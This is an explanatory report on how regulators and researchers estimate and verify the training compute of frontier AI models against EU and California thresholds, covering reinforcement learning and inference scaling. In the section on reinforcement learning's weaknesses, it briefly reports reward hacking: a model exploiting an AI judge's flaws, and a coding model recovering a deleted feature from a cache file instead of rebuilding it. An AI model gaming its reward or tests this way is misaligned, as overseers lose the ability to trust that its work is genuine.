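OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 within six months of each other in 2025 and did not publish how many operations it used to train either model. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates how much computation AI developers use. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute, the measure that compute thresholds use, even though it came later and outperformed GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

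Until then, OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times as much computation for each whole-numbered GPT as for the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pre-training alone, ten times California's threshold, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

### How Epoch ranked the two models

Epoch had no logs or chip counts, so it estimated GPT-5's training compute from what OpenAI stood to gain from different kinds of training and how little time the company had. Until about September 2024, most developers of language models used around a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers developed new ways of training models to reason at length before answering, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer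 cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance.

In its illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million and $2 million. Heim and Koessler estimated a cost of about $70 million for 10^26 operations. At that price, the first budget would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 operations and the second about 3.1 × 10^25. The first model would be well above California's threshold and the second well below it, though they would be equally capable.

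This explains why OpenAI could have used less computation, but not why it didn't give GPT-4.5 the same post-training to get an even better model. Epoch says post-training needs many experiments and a lot of carefully made data, and experiments on a larger model take more time and chips. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. So OpenAI probably took a smaller model and post-trained it as far as it could in the time available.

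Both parts of this argument are uncertain. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and notes that it varies between benchmarks. The account of OpenAI's motives is plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. The ranking of the two models is therefore more certain than any compute figure for either, but it depends on Epoch's choice to count only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the whole effort behind GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than the effort behind GPT-4.5.

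A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch also asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the large one. Epoch doesn't claim that OpenAI did this with GPT-5. But if GPT-4.5 did supply data for GPT-5, including GPT-4.5's training compute would put GPT-5's total above GPT-4.5's.

Epoch expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months, so it would soon use as much compute as pre-training. Further gains would then require larger totals again. Epoch's best guess was that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Even so, any new method that needs little compute at first could cause another dip, and a compute threshold could miss models released during it.

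### Two ways to count operations

A developer can work out its training compute from the hardware it used. The formula is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rating, and utilization is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's methods document, *Estimation*, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical utilization for large training runs.

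Suppose a developer runs 25,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, for 60 days at 35 per cent utilization. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is 25,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 5.2 × 10^6, or about 4.5 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold and below California's. At 50 per cent utilization the total would be about 6.5 × 10^25, and the developer would still have no duty to report in California.

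The other method ignores the chips and works from the model's design. For a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, the usual approximation is:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, so each token takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which determines how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about six operations per parameter for each token. If the model goes through the data more than once, the developer also multiplies by the number of times it does so.

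Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 4.5 × 10^25 operations, the same as in the hardware example. Epoch used this method for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Epoch's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 operations implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The word "active" matters because many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, an estimate based on the full trillion is ten times too high.

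Epoch prefers the design method when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization. But the design method counts only the training that the developer describes. If a fault forces the developer to repeat ten days of training, the formula counts those operations only once.

### Number precision

Chips do arithmetic faster with numbers stored in fewer bits. Nvidia's H100 does about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. A developer that uses the hardware formula must therefore enter the chip's speed at the precision, or number of bits, it trained with. Epoch gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose makers did not report the precision they used, an omission that alone could change the estimate fourfold.

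The precision of the numbers used in training also affects how much training fits under a threshold. Epoch doesn't adjust for it, and California's definition of a frontier model treats all integer and floating-point operations alike. If the developer with 25,000 chips trained in 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, its total after 60 days would be about 9 × 10^25 operations. On the same chips, a run in 16-bit numbers has the same count as a run half as long in 8-bit numbers.

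The word "operation" can mislead in a similar way. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step, which Epoch counts as two operations to match how manufacturers rate their chips. A developer that counted it as one would report half the true figure.

### Deciding what belongs in the total

The formulas count the computation in one stage of training, but a modern model goes through several stages and requires other computation besides. According to a joint article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, pre-training once made up 90 to 99 per cent of the total, so the rest hardly mattered. Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and reward models have since made the computation outside pre-training significant.

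In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rollouts, which are its attempts at a task. Producing a rollout takes only forward passes, about two operations per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes another six. If the developer trains on every rollout, producing them adds a third to the computation used for learning. If it trains on only one in four, it uses eight operations to produce rollouts for every six it uses for learning, and a rule that counted only the computation that changes the parameters would miss more than half of the total.

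Many developers also train a separate reward model to score the rollouts. DeepMind and Epoch's writers note that a laboratory may generate millions of answers to build one. They add that OpenAI's researchers credited much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier". Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For phi-4, a Microsoft model that the article calls an extreme case, it took about a quarter of the pre-training budget.

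An invented model shows how much the choice can matter.

| Item | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Learning from rollouts | 0.9 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^25 |
| Producing the rollouts, of which the developer keeps a quarter | 1.2 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^26 |
| Training the reward model | 0.6 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^26 |
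| Pre-training steps repeated after a fault | 0.5 × 10^25 | 1.12 × 10^26 |

The broadest total is about 40 per cent higher than the total for pre-training and learning alone. California's law mentions reinforcement learning, so the rollouts arguably count there, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. The developer could say that its total is 9.1 × 10^25 and that it has no duty to report. Under the EU's rules, which count private synthetic data but not the training of reward models, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26 if rollouts count in full. An abandoned run raises the same difficulty as the repeated steps. It used compute but contributed nothing to the finished model except what the researchers learned, and the EU excludes such computation.

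Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method of measuring training compute, but they thought the details were not critical because the computation used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 40 per cent error would shift the date on which developers crossed a threshold by a few months. This argument is weaker when new models can use less computation than their predecessors. Epoch found that most of the best models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its computation. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so those models used less than about 6.3 × 10^25. At that level, many models can stay under California's threshold for years, and which of them cross it can depend on the counting rule.

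### The Commission's 30 per cent, and Erben's proposals

The European Commission lets providers use either formula, as long as the estimate is within its 30 per cent margin and they record how they made it, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, a law firm's summary.

A developer can meet that standard with modest records. If it knows its chips and dates but guesses that utilization was 40 per cent, and the true value is between 30 and 50, its error is at most about a third. Measuring utilization brings the error comfortably inside the margin. Confusing 8-bit with 16-bit speeds puts the estimate well outside it, because the result is wrong by a factor of two. Near the threshold, even an error within the margin can matter. A developer that expects a total of 8 × 10^24 operations has no duty to notify, but if the true total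 is 30 per cent higher, the model will finish above the threshold, at 1.04 × 10^25.

Outside researchers Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined training compute thresholds for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission (2025) says that their report and five others in the series informed its guidelines.

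Erben and colleagues propose that a developer should notify the regulator when it commits resources to pre-training. By then it has usually chosen the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of chips, so it can use both formulas before the run begins. They also ask for clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold. An early estimate is less reliable for post-training, because a developer may decide how much reinforcement learning to do months after it books the chips for pre-training, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the ability of a model like GPT-5.

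To decide on later changes, Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the threshold and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that they also favor raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. The Commission would then receive many fewer notices. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 operations to train. Among those with a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, exceeded 10^26.

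GPT-5 suggests that a leading model may need less computation than the one it replaces, which is a reason not to raise the threshold. Writers at DeepMind and Epoch add that regulators can deal with better pre-training by adjusting the threshold from time to time, but that when developers change which kinds of computation they rely on, adjusting the threshold alone is unlikely to be enough. A review would also have to reconsider which kinds of computation count toward the total.

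### Estimating closed models from outside

Outsiders checking a developer's claim without its cooperation have far less information than the developer. When a company reveals neither its chips nor its model's design, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It collects scores for models whose training compute it knows, fits a curve for each benchmark, and finds how much compute would normally produce the closed model's scores.

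Epoch tested the method by hiding known figures and trying to recover them. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so it wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold. Epoch's list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. A 2.2-fold error in either direction gives a range of 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, which includes California's threshold.

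This method also assumes the link between training compute and ability that GPT-5 weakened. It will overestimate the training compute of a model that is unusually good for the amount it used. Epoch recognizes this and leaves such estimates out of its research on how compute and ability are related. It also declined to use the method for models such as o1, which reason at length before answering, because their scores may relate to training compute in a different way. That is why Epoch could argue that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but couldn't use this method to estimate how much it used.

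Epoch grades its estimates by how far the truth might lie from them. The range is a factor of 3 in either direction for its most confident grade, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for speculative estimates. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, since it relies on secondhand reports about hardware and duration. A factor of 31 around 2.1 × 10^25 runs from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, which includes both thresholds. Even the most confident grade allows much more error than the Commission's 30 per cent, so an outside estimate can give officials a reason to ask questions but can rarely show that a declared figure is false.

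Even estimates of this quality are scarce for the closed models of 2026. No research organization appears to have published an operation count for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says that OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 chips at a data center in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days, but gives no source for the duration. If the chips were of Nvidia's GB200 generation, which perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit numbers, the hardware formula with utilization of 30 to 50 per cent gives roughly 6 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If they were as slow as the H100, the lowest estimate would be about 2.3 × 10^26. All of these estimates are above 10^26, in line with Epoch's forecast for GPT-6, but they assume that the chips spent the whole period on one training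 run.

A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that training Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10^27 operations. The estimate uses no data from the training run. The commenter guesses that Anthropic could give the run 300 megawatts of computing power, enough for about 200,000 H100 chips, and assumes that the chips ran for three months at 40 per cent utilization in 8-bit numbers. The same chips would do half as many operations in 16-bit numbers.

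Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates the computing capacity of five large developers, with separate figures for research, training and inference. Such figures could show that a company had enough chips for a training run above a threshold, but not how much computation it used for a particular model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments.

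### Developer logs

Regulators can ask for a developer's training logs, which outsiders lack. These normally record which chips ran, for how long, how many tokens the model processed and how its error fell during training. An auditor can enter these data in both formulas and compare the answers. The 25,000 chips in the earlier example could do at most 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 60 days at peak speed. If the count calculated from the model's design is 4.5 × 10^25, utilization was 35 per cent, which is normal. If the developer declared 9 × 10^24, utilization would be about 7 per cent, and the auditor would want to know what the chips did for the rest of the time.

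This comparison catches honest mistakes and careless understatement, but it can't detect a developer that leaves out an entire run or edits its records so that the false figures agree with each other. Governments still use logs, and the EU's AI Office can demand them from developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which surveyed EU and US rules and Britain's voluntary arrangements in April 2026, found that all of them relied on developers' figures and none had an independent technical way to check them.

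### Cloud billing records

When a company rents its chips, the cloud provider holds a second set of records and has less reason to lie about them. Providers already log the type of chip, the hours used, the network connections and the power drawn for billing and fraud detection. The survey rates monitoring with these records as deployable now. It describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

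Billing records can prove a maximum for training compute. A developer that rented 25,000 chips for 60 days cannot have done more than 1.3 × 10^26 operations with them. But that maximum is almost three times the true figure in the example, and the bill doesn't show which hours went to training the model and which to experiments or serving customers.

The records are also incomplete when a developer owns its chips or splits a run among several providers. OpenAI, for example, had to train GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single one had enough capacity, according to its chief system architect, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*. A provider that operated one of those clusters would have seen only part of the run. Cloud companies keep these records for their own purposes, but no EU or state rule on frontier models requires them to report a customer's total.

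### Re-running parts of the training

A stricter check requires the developer to show that the declared training produces the declared model. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes combining three measures. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's parameters for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep a full record of the run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. Governments would track sales of advanced chips so that nobody could assemble a large hidden stock.

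An inspector would then choose two neighboring saved copies, start from the earlier one, repeat the declared steps on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the later one. Repeating the whole run would take far too much computation, but the inspector could re-run a sample. Re-running 30 segments out of 10,000 takes 0.3 per cent of the original computation.

How well a sample works depends on how the developer cheats. If it invents a tenth of the segments, 30 random choices will include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. But a developer that wants to understate its compute would do better to delete a stretch of real training, leaving one unexplained jump between two saved copies. Thirty random choices would find that segment only 0.3 per cent of the time. Inspectors can respond by re-running the segments in which the parameters changed most. A developer could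 then hide the jump by faking a series of small steps, but none of those steps would match when re-run, so a random sample would find them.

Two chips running the same program may also add numbers in different orders and get slightly different results, so inspectors must accept small mismatches, and a developer can try to hide cheating within that tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud followed up in 2023 with methods for checking that the declared data went into the model, and reported that these caught the known attacks on earlier schemes. No such check can show that a developer has declared all its runs unless inspectors also know where its chips are. A re-run also doesn't reveal how much computation went into the private model that wrote the training data.

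To re-run the training, inspectors would need the developer's data and code, which companies guard closely, and similar chips of their own. The EU and state rules don't require this. The 2026 survey places cryptographic proof of training, a related technique, among the least mature ways of governing AI through hardware.

### Evidence from the chips

If chips counted operations and signed the result, a regulator would depend less on the developer's honesty. The survey describes several designs. One would put thousands of security blocks on a chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another design would place a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. It is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure.

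A meter of this kind would prove how much work a chip did but not which model the work was for, so a regulator would still need fingerprints like those in Shavit's proposal to link the count to a particular training run. Metering would also miss older chips without a meter, and a government with enough skill and money might open the hardware and alter it. The survey recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as seals do in nuclear inspections, because no design can rule tampering out.

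No working prototype of such a meter exists. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work had started in 2026, regulators could start relying on the meters sometime between about 2031 and 2034.

H100 chips already have counters that track operations, memory use and power. Engineers designed these counters to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its control software, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to deceive. They would be more useful where a cloud provider operates the chips and reports on a customer's run, because the customer would need the provider's help to falsify the reading.

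## From GPT-4o to o1: capability added after pre-training

Even an accurate count of operations gives every operation the same weight. In September 2024 OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, which scored far above the company's general model GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions. OpenAI probably achieved this with a small amount of extra training. If so, these late operations added more ability than the same number would have added in pre-training, but hardly raised the total used to decide whether a model crosses a compute threshold.

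### How reinforcement learning leads to long reasoning

The most detailed public account of this kind of training comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made the model R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on examples.

The method needs questions whose answers a program can check. A mathematics problem has a known final number, and a programming task comes with tests that the code must pass. Training then repeats a cycle:

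1. The software draws 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each, with its reasoning first and its final answer at the end. The answers differ because the model chooses each word fragment partly at random.
2. A program scores each answer for correctness and for following the required layout. The content of the reasoning doesn't affect the score.
3. The software compares each answer with the other 15 to the same question: relative score = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group.
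4. The software adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write answers like those with positive relative scores and less likely to write answers like the rest. It limits each adjustment so that the model does not drift too far from a recent copy of itself.

Suppose all 16 answers follow the layout and 4 of them are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on a model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time. DeepSeek's model could, because its pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code.

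DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these cycles. The scores did not reward length, but the answers grew steadily longer. Answers are more often correct when the model checks its steps or drops a failed approach and tries another, so training makes checking and retrying more common. Guo and colleagues noticed a sudden increase in the word "wait" where the model went back over its work. After 8,200 cycles they doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and the length and accuracy of the answers jumped.

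Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do with luck. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code-editing software company Cursor, tests this on the company's own model by tracking both the average score and the best score among several attempts. If training had only made lucky solutions more frequent, the best score should have stayed flat, but both scores rose. This is one company's result on coding tasks, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can add new abilities.

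The method is weaker where no program can check the answer. When DeepSeek used a second model to judge helpfulness, longer training taught the main model to exploit the judge's flaws. Even automatic tests leave loopholes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that had to rebuild a deleted feature and instead recovered part of it from a leftover cache file. Unfortunately, some dangerous skills are easy to check, because a program can tell whether an attack on a test computer got in.

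### The o1 and R1-Zero results

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 at a high reasoning setting. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. The researchers estimate that the extra training probably used less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published how many operations o1's training took, and the researchers are not certain that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o.

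They also say that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. Nobody has run that experiment, but the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used supports this. Under that law, 10 per cent more compute reduces prediction error by about 1.4 per cent, less than the 2 per cent reduction that reliably shows improvement.

R1-Zero is easier to check. The same writers report that its score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 per cent after 8,000 training cycles, using about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. Guo and colleagues now report a rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over the whole run, while *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports a rise from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

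The figure of a fifth looks much too high. DeepSeek pre-trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers (10,400 × 512). Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, they would total about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. At eight operations per active parameter for each token (two to write it and six to learn from it), that is about 6.3 × 10^22 operations, or 2 per cent of pre-training.

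A calculation from the hardware gives a similar result. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for export to China, for 198 hours. At their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the chips could have done 3.6 × 10^23 operations in that time. Epoch AI assumes elsewhere that chips reach only 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, which would make the share 0.6 to 2.2 per cent. Neither calculation includes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments.

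The corrected share strengthens the argument, since a gain of about 60 points came from about 2 per cent more computation. It puts R1-Zero's total at about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting the reinforcement learning in full would not have triggered a notice, even at the original figure of a fifth. A company that gave DeepSeek's open base model the same training would also fall far below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models.

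### The post-training share in 2026

Developers have used far more reinforcement learning since those runs. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that the laboratories were "laser focused" on using more reinforcement learning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published the share of compute they used for reinforcement learning in any 2026 model.

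Cursor has given figures for smaller models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) reports 20 times more reinforcement learning than for the previous version, on the same pre-trained model. Post-training used more compute than pre-training. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. *介绍 Composer 2.5*, the Chinese edition of Cursor's product page, puts 85 per cent of the model's compute in additional training and reinforcement learning. That is 5.7 times the compute used for the base model, though it includes further pre-training on code.

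Cursor doesn't say whether "compute" means operations or chip time, which can make a large difference. Chips run further below their peak speed in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, where Epoch AI assumes they reach 15 to 35 per cent of it. If chips ran at 10 per cent of peak in all of Cursor's training and 25 per cent in Moonshot's, 85 per cent of the chip time would be only 69 per cent of the operations.

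Whether the EU's upper tier applies could depend on whether the 85 per cent refers to operations or chip time. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as DeepSeek used, training the base model took about 2.8 × 10^24 operations. Composer 2.5 would then total 1.9 × 10^25 operations on the first reading and 9.3 × 10^24 on the second, and the EU's threshold lies between the two. In both cases Cursor added far more than a third of the original compute, so it would be the provider of the new model under the Commission's criterion. California's threshold is at least five times either total.

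Yet Composer 2.5 came close to much larger developers' models at coding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 69.3 per cent, compared with 69.4 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 82.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though the rivals' scores are self-reported. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Cursor says it is now training a larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. On these estimates, that would be between 9.3 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^26 operations, close to or above California's threshold.

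### Why a single sum can mislead

The argument of the DeepMind and Epoch AI writers has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulators use training compute to pick out the models most likely to have dangerous abilities.
2. A single sum gives an operation of pre-training and an operation of reinforcement learning the same weight.
3. For some abilities, an operation of reinforcement learning has recently added far more than another operation of pre-training.
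4. Developers choose how much of each to use, and they keep changing the mix.
5. So a model with a lower total can be more capable than one with a higher total, and a threshold that suited the old mix can miss it.

The conclusion follows, but how much it matters in practice depends on what the threshold is for. A first filter needs only to catch the most capable models, and the writers themselves expect these to keep coming from the developers who spend the most compute. The threshold is more likely to miss models that are somewhat behind the leaders but strong in one field.

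The claim about unequal operations also needs qualifying. The gains vary by task. DeepSeek reports that R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, was not hugely better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning. The gains also depend on pre-training. A little reinforcement learning improved R1-Zero so much because DeepSeek had already used 3.3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train its base model. The same run on a weak base model would have found few correct answers to reinforce.

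Not all of o1's gain came directly from the extra training, because o1 also used more computation on each answer than GPT-4o did.

### Ord on how reinforcement learning scales

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of Oxford University tries to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of longer answers. He compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, which Anthropic probably used as its base. At similar answer lengths, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from writing about 30 times as much. In posts on the same question, Ord (2025) attributes 82, 63 and 92 per cent of the gains on three benchmarks to longer reasoning.

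This weakens the claim that the training operations themselves are so productive, but it does little to support using a compute threshold. The base model could not have made good use of such long reasoning without the reinforcement learning. The few extra training operations made the ability available, but bringing it out takes computation when someone runs the model, and the threshold doesn't count that computation.

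Ord also finds that the returns to reinforcement learning compute shrink quickly. OpenAI's launch charts for o1 plot the model's AIME score against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used per answer. A hundredfold increase in compute per answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66. Each tenfold increase adds a similar number of points, so going from 20 to 80 would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI's chart for o3, the successor to o1, fits this pattern, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26 to 88.

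From these slopes and earlier estimates of how inference compares with pre-training, Ord reckons that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning would bring about the same gain as a hundredfold increase in pre-training. Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total compute only because developers started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning adds 1 per cent to the compute of pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total to only 1.1 times pre-training. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

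Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely with longer reasoning, but it calls the scaling data thin. Ord reads slopes from a few points on charts that OpenAI published without absolute figures. The choice of algorithm also matters. In a study of much smaller runs, one method improved more than twice as steeply as the one DeepSeek used. Reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks that they could not have done before with any amount of extra computation per answer. These are good reasons to doubt that 10,000 is a constant, or that any lasting exchange rate exists between reinforcement learning and pre-training.

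### Changing what the threshold counts

California's cumulative clause adds reinforcement learning to pre-training. If the extra training is 10 per cent of pre-training, as the guess for o1 allows, counting it changes whether a model reaches the threshold only if pre-training took between about 9.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Without such a clause, most of the operations used to train a model like Composer 2.5 would go uncounted. The cumulative sum therefore works well for large amounts of reinforcement learning, but Ord expects each operation to add the least capability there.

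A regulator could also give some kinds of computation more weight. Suppose a model took 5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 4 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning, and performs like an older model pre-trained with 2 × 10^26. For the weighted sum to equal 2 × 10^26, the regulator would have to count each operation of reinforcement learning about 37 times. If the developer then did ten times as much reinforcement learning, that would be worth 2.2 times the pre-training by Ord's rough rule, so the new model would perform like one pre-trained with about 4.3 × 10^26. The weighted sum would be 1.6 × 10^27, almost four times that. The regulator could lower the weight as the amount of reinforcement learning grows, but it would have to recalculate the weights whenever algorithms improved, and probably set them separately for each ability.

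Weighting some kinds of computation more heavily than others would also give developers a reason to relabel their training. DeepSeek built R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected model-written answers. A developer could shift work from one to the other to reduce its weighted total. The DeepMind and Epoch AI researchers recommend studying better measures, and say nobody yet understands how the different kinds of computation combine.

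A separate limit on post-training would avoid the need for an exchange rate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, includes one in its proposed treaty. Such a limit would easily cover Composer 2.5, but it might have to be very low to cover R1-Zero, whose post-training took at most about 6 × 10^22 operations. Typical fine-tuning of a model pre-trained with 3 × 10^25 operations takes about five times as much, so a fixed limit low enough to cover R1-Zero would also cover routine work on every large model. A limit set as a share of pre-training does little better, because R1-Zero's 2 per cent is only slightly above the 1 per cent usual for fine-tuning.

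The limit would work better if it applied only to reinforcement learning on particular tasks, such as breaking into computers, because regulators could then set it very low without covering ordinary fine-tuning. But regulators would have to rely on developers to describe their training tasks honestly, and general programming practice may improve the same skills.

Any limit on post-training also needs a rule for when counting starts and stops. Cursor uses its customers' reactions as a training signal and releases improved versions of Composer several times a day. Each update may be tiny, so the regulator would have to add them up. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that reasoning models caught model-based thresholds "flat-footed" and that constant updates make a single model a poor target for regulation. He would regulate the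 company instead, and would cover the models it uses only internally.

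## OpenAI's gpt-oss models: trading training compute for computation at the time of use

Much of o1's gain came from longer answers, and compute thresholds don't count the computation used to produce them. Two open models that OpenAI released together in August 2025, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, help show how far such computation can replace training. Users can set both models to low, medium or high reasoning effort, and higher settings usually make them write more reasoning before they answer.

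OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours to train and the smaller one just over a tenth as many. At 30 to 50 per cent utilization, the larger model's training used between 2.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit numbers, or twice that in 8-bit numbers. Both models are therefore probably below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

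### How extra computation improves an answer

A model can spend more computation on a question by reasoning for longer, as o1 does. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model answers the same question many times independently. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and 99 per cent for 500.

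Having a model attempt a problem many times helps only if there is a way to pick out a correct answer. If the task is to write a program that passes automatic tests, the tests can pick it out. Otherwise, the user can take the most common answer, which works if the correct answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. The user can also have a second model score the attempts, but even a good scorer can fail when correct answers are rare. If 1 attempt in 1,000 is correct, and the scorer accepts every correct answer and 1 per cent of the wrong ones, only about 9 per cent of the accepted answers are correct.

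The gains also shrink as computation grows. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a theory in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation, the same pattern that Ord read from OpenAI's charts for o1.

### Ord's argument about models in use

In February 2025 Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this computation could defeat compute thresholds. He suggested a rule of thumb:

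effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations is at a tenth of the EU's threshold. If someone runs it with 10,000 times the usual computation, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations, which is ten times California's threshold. The developer would still have no duty to report under either law.

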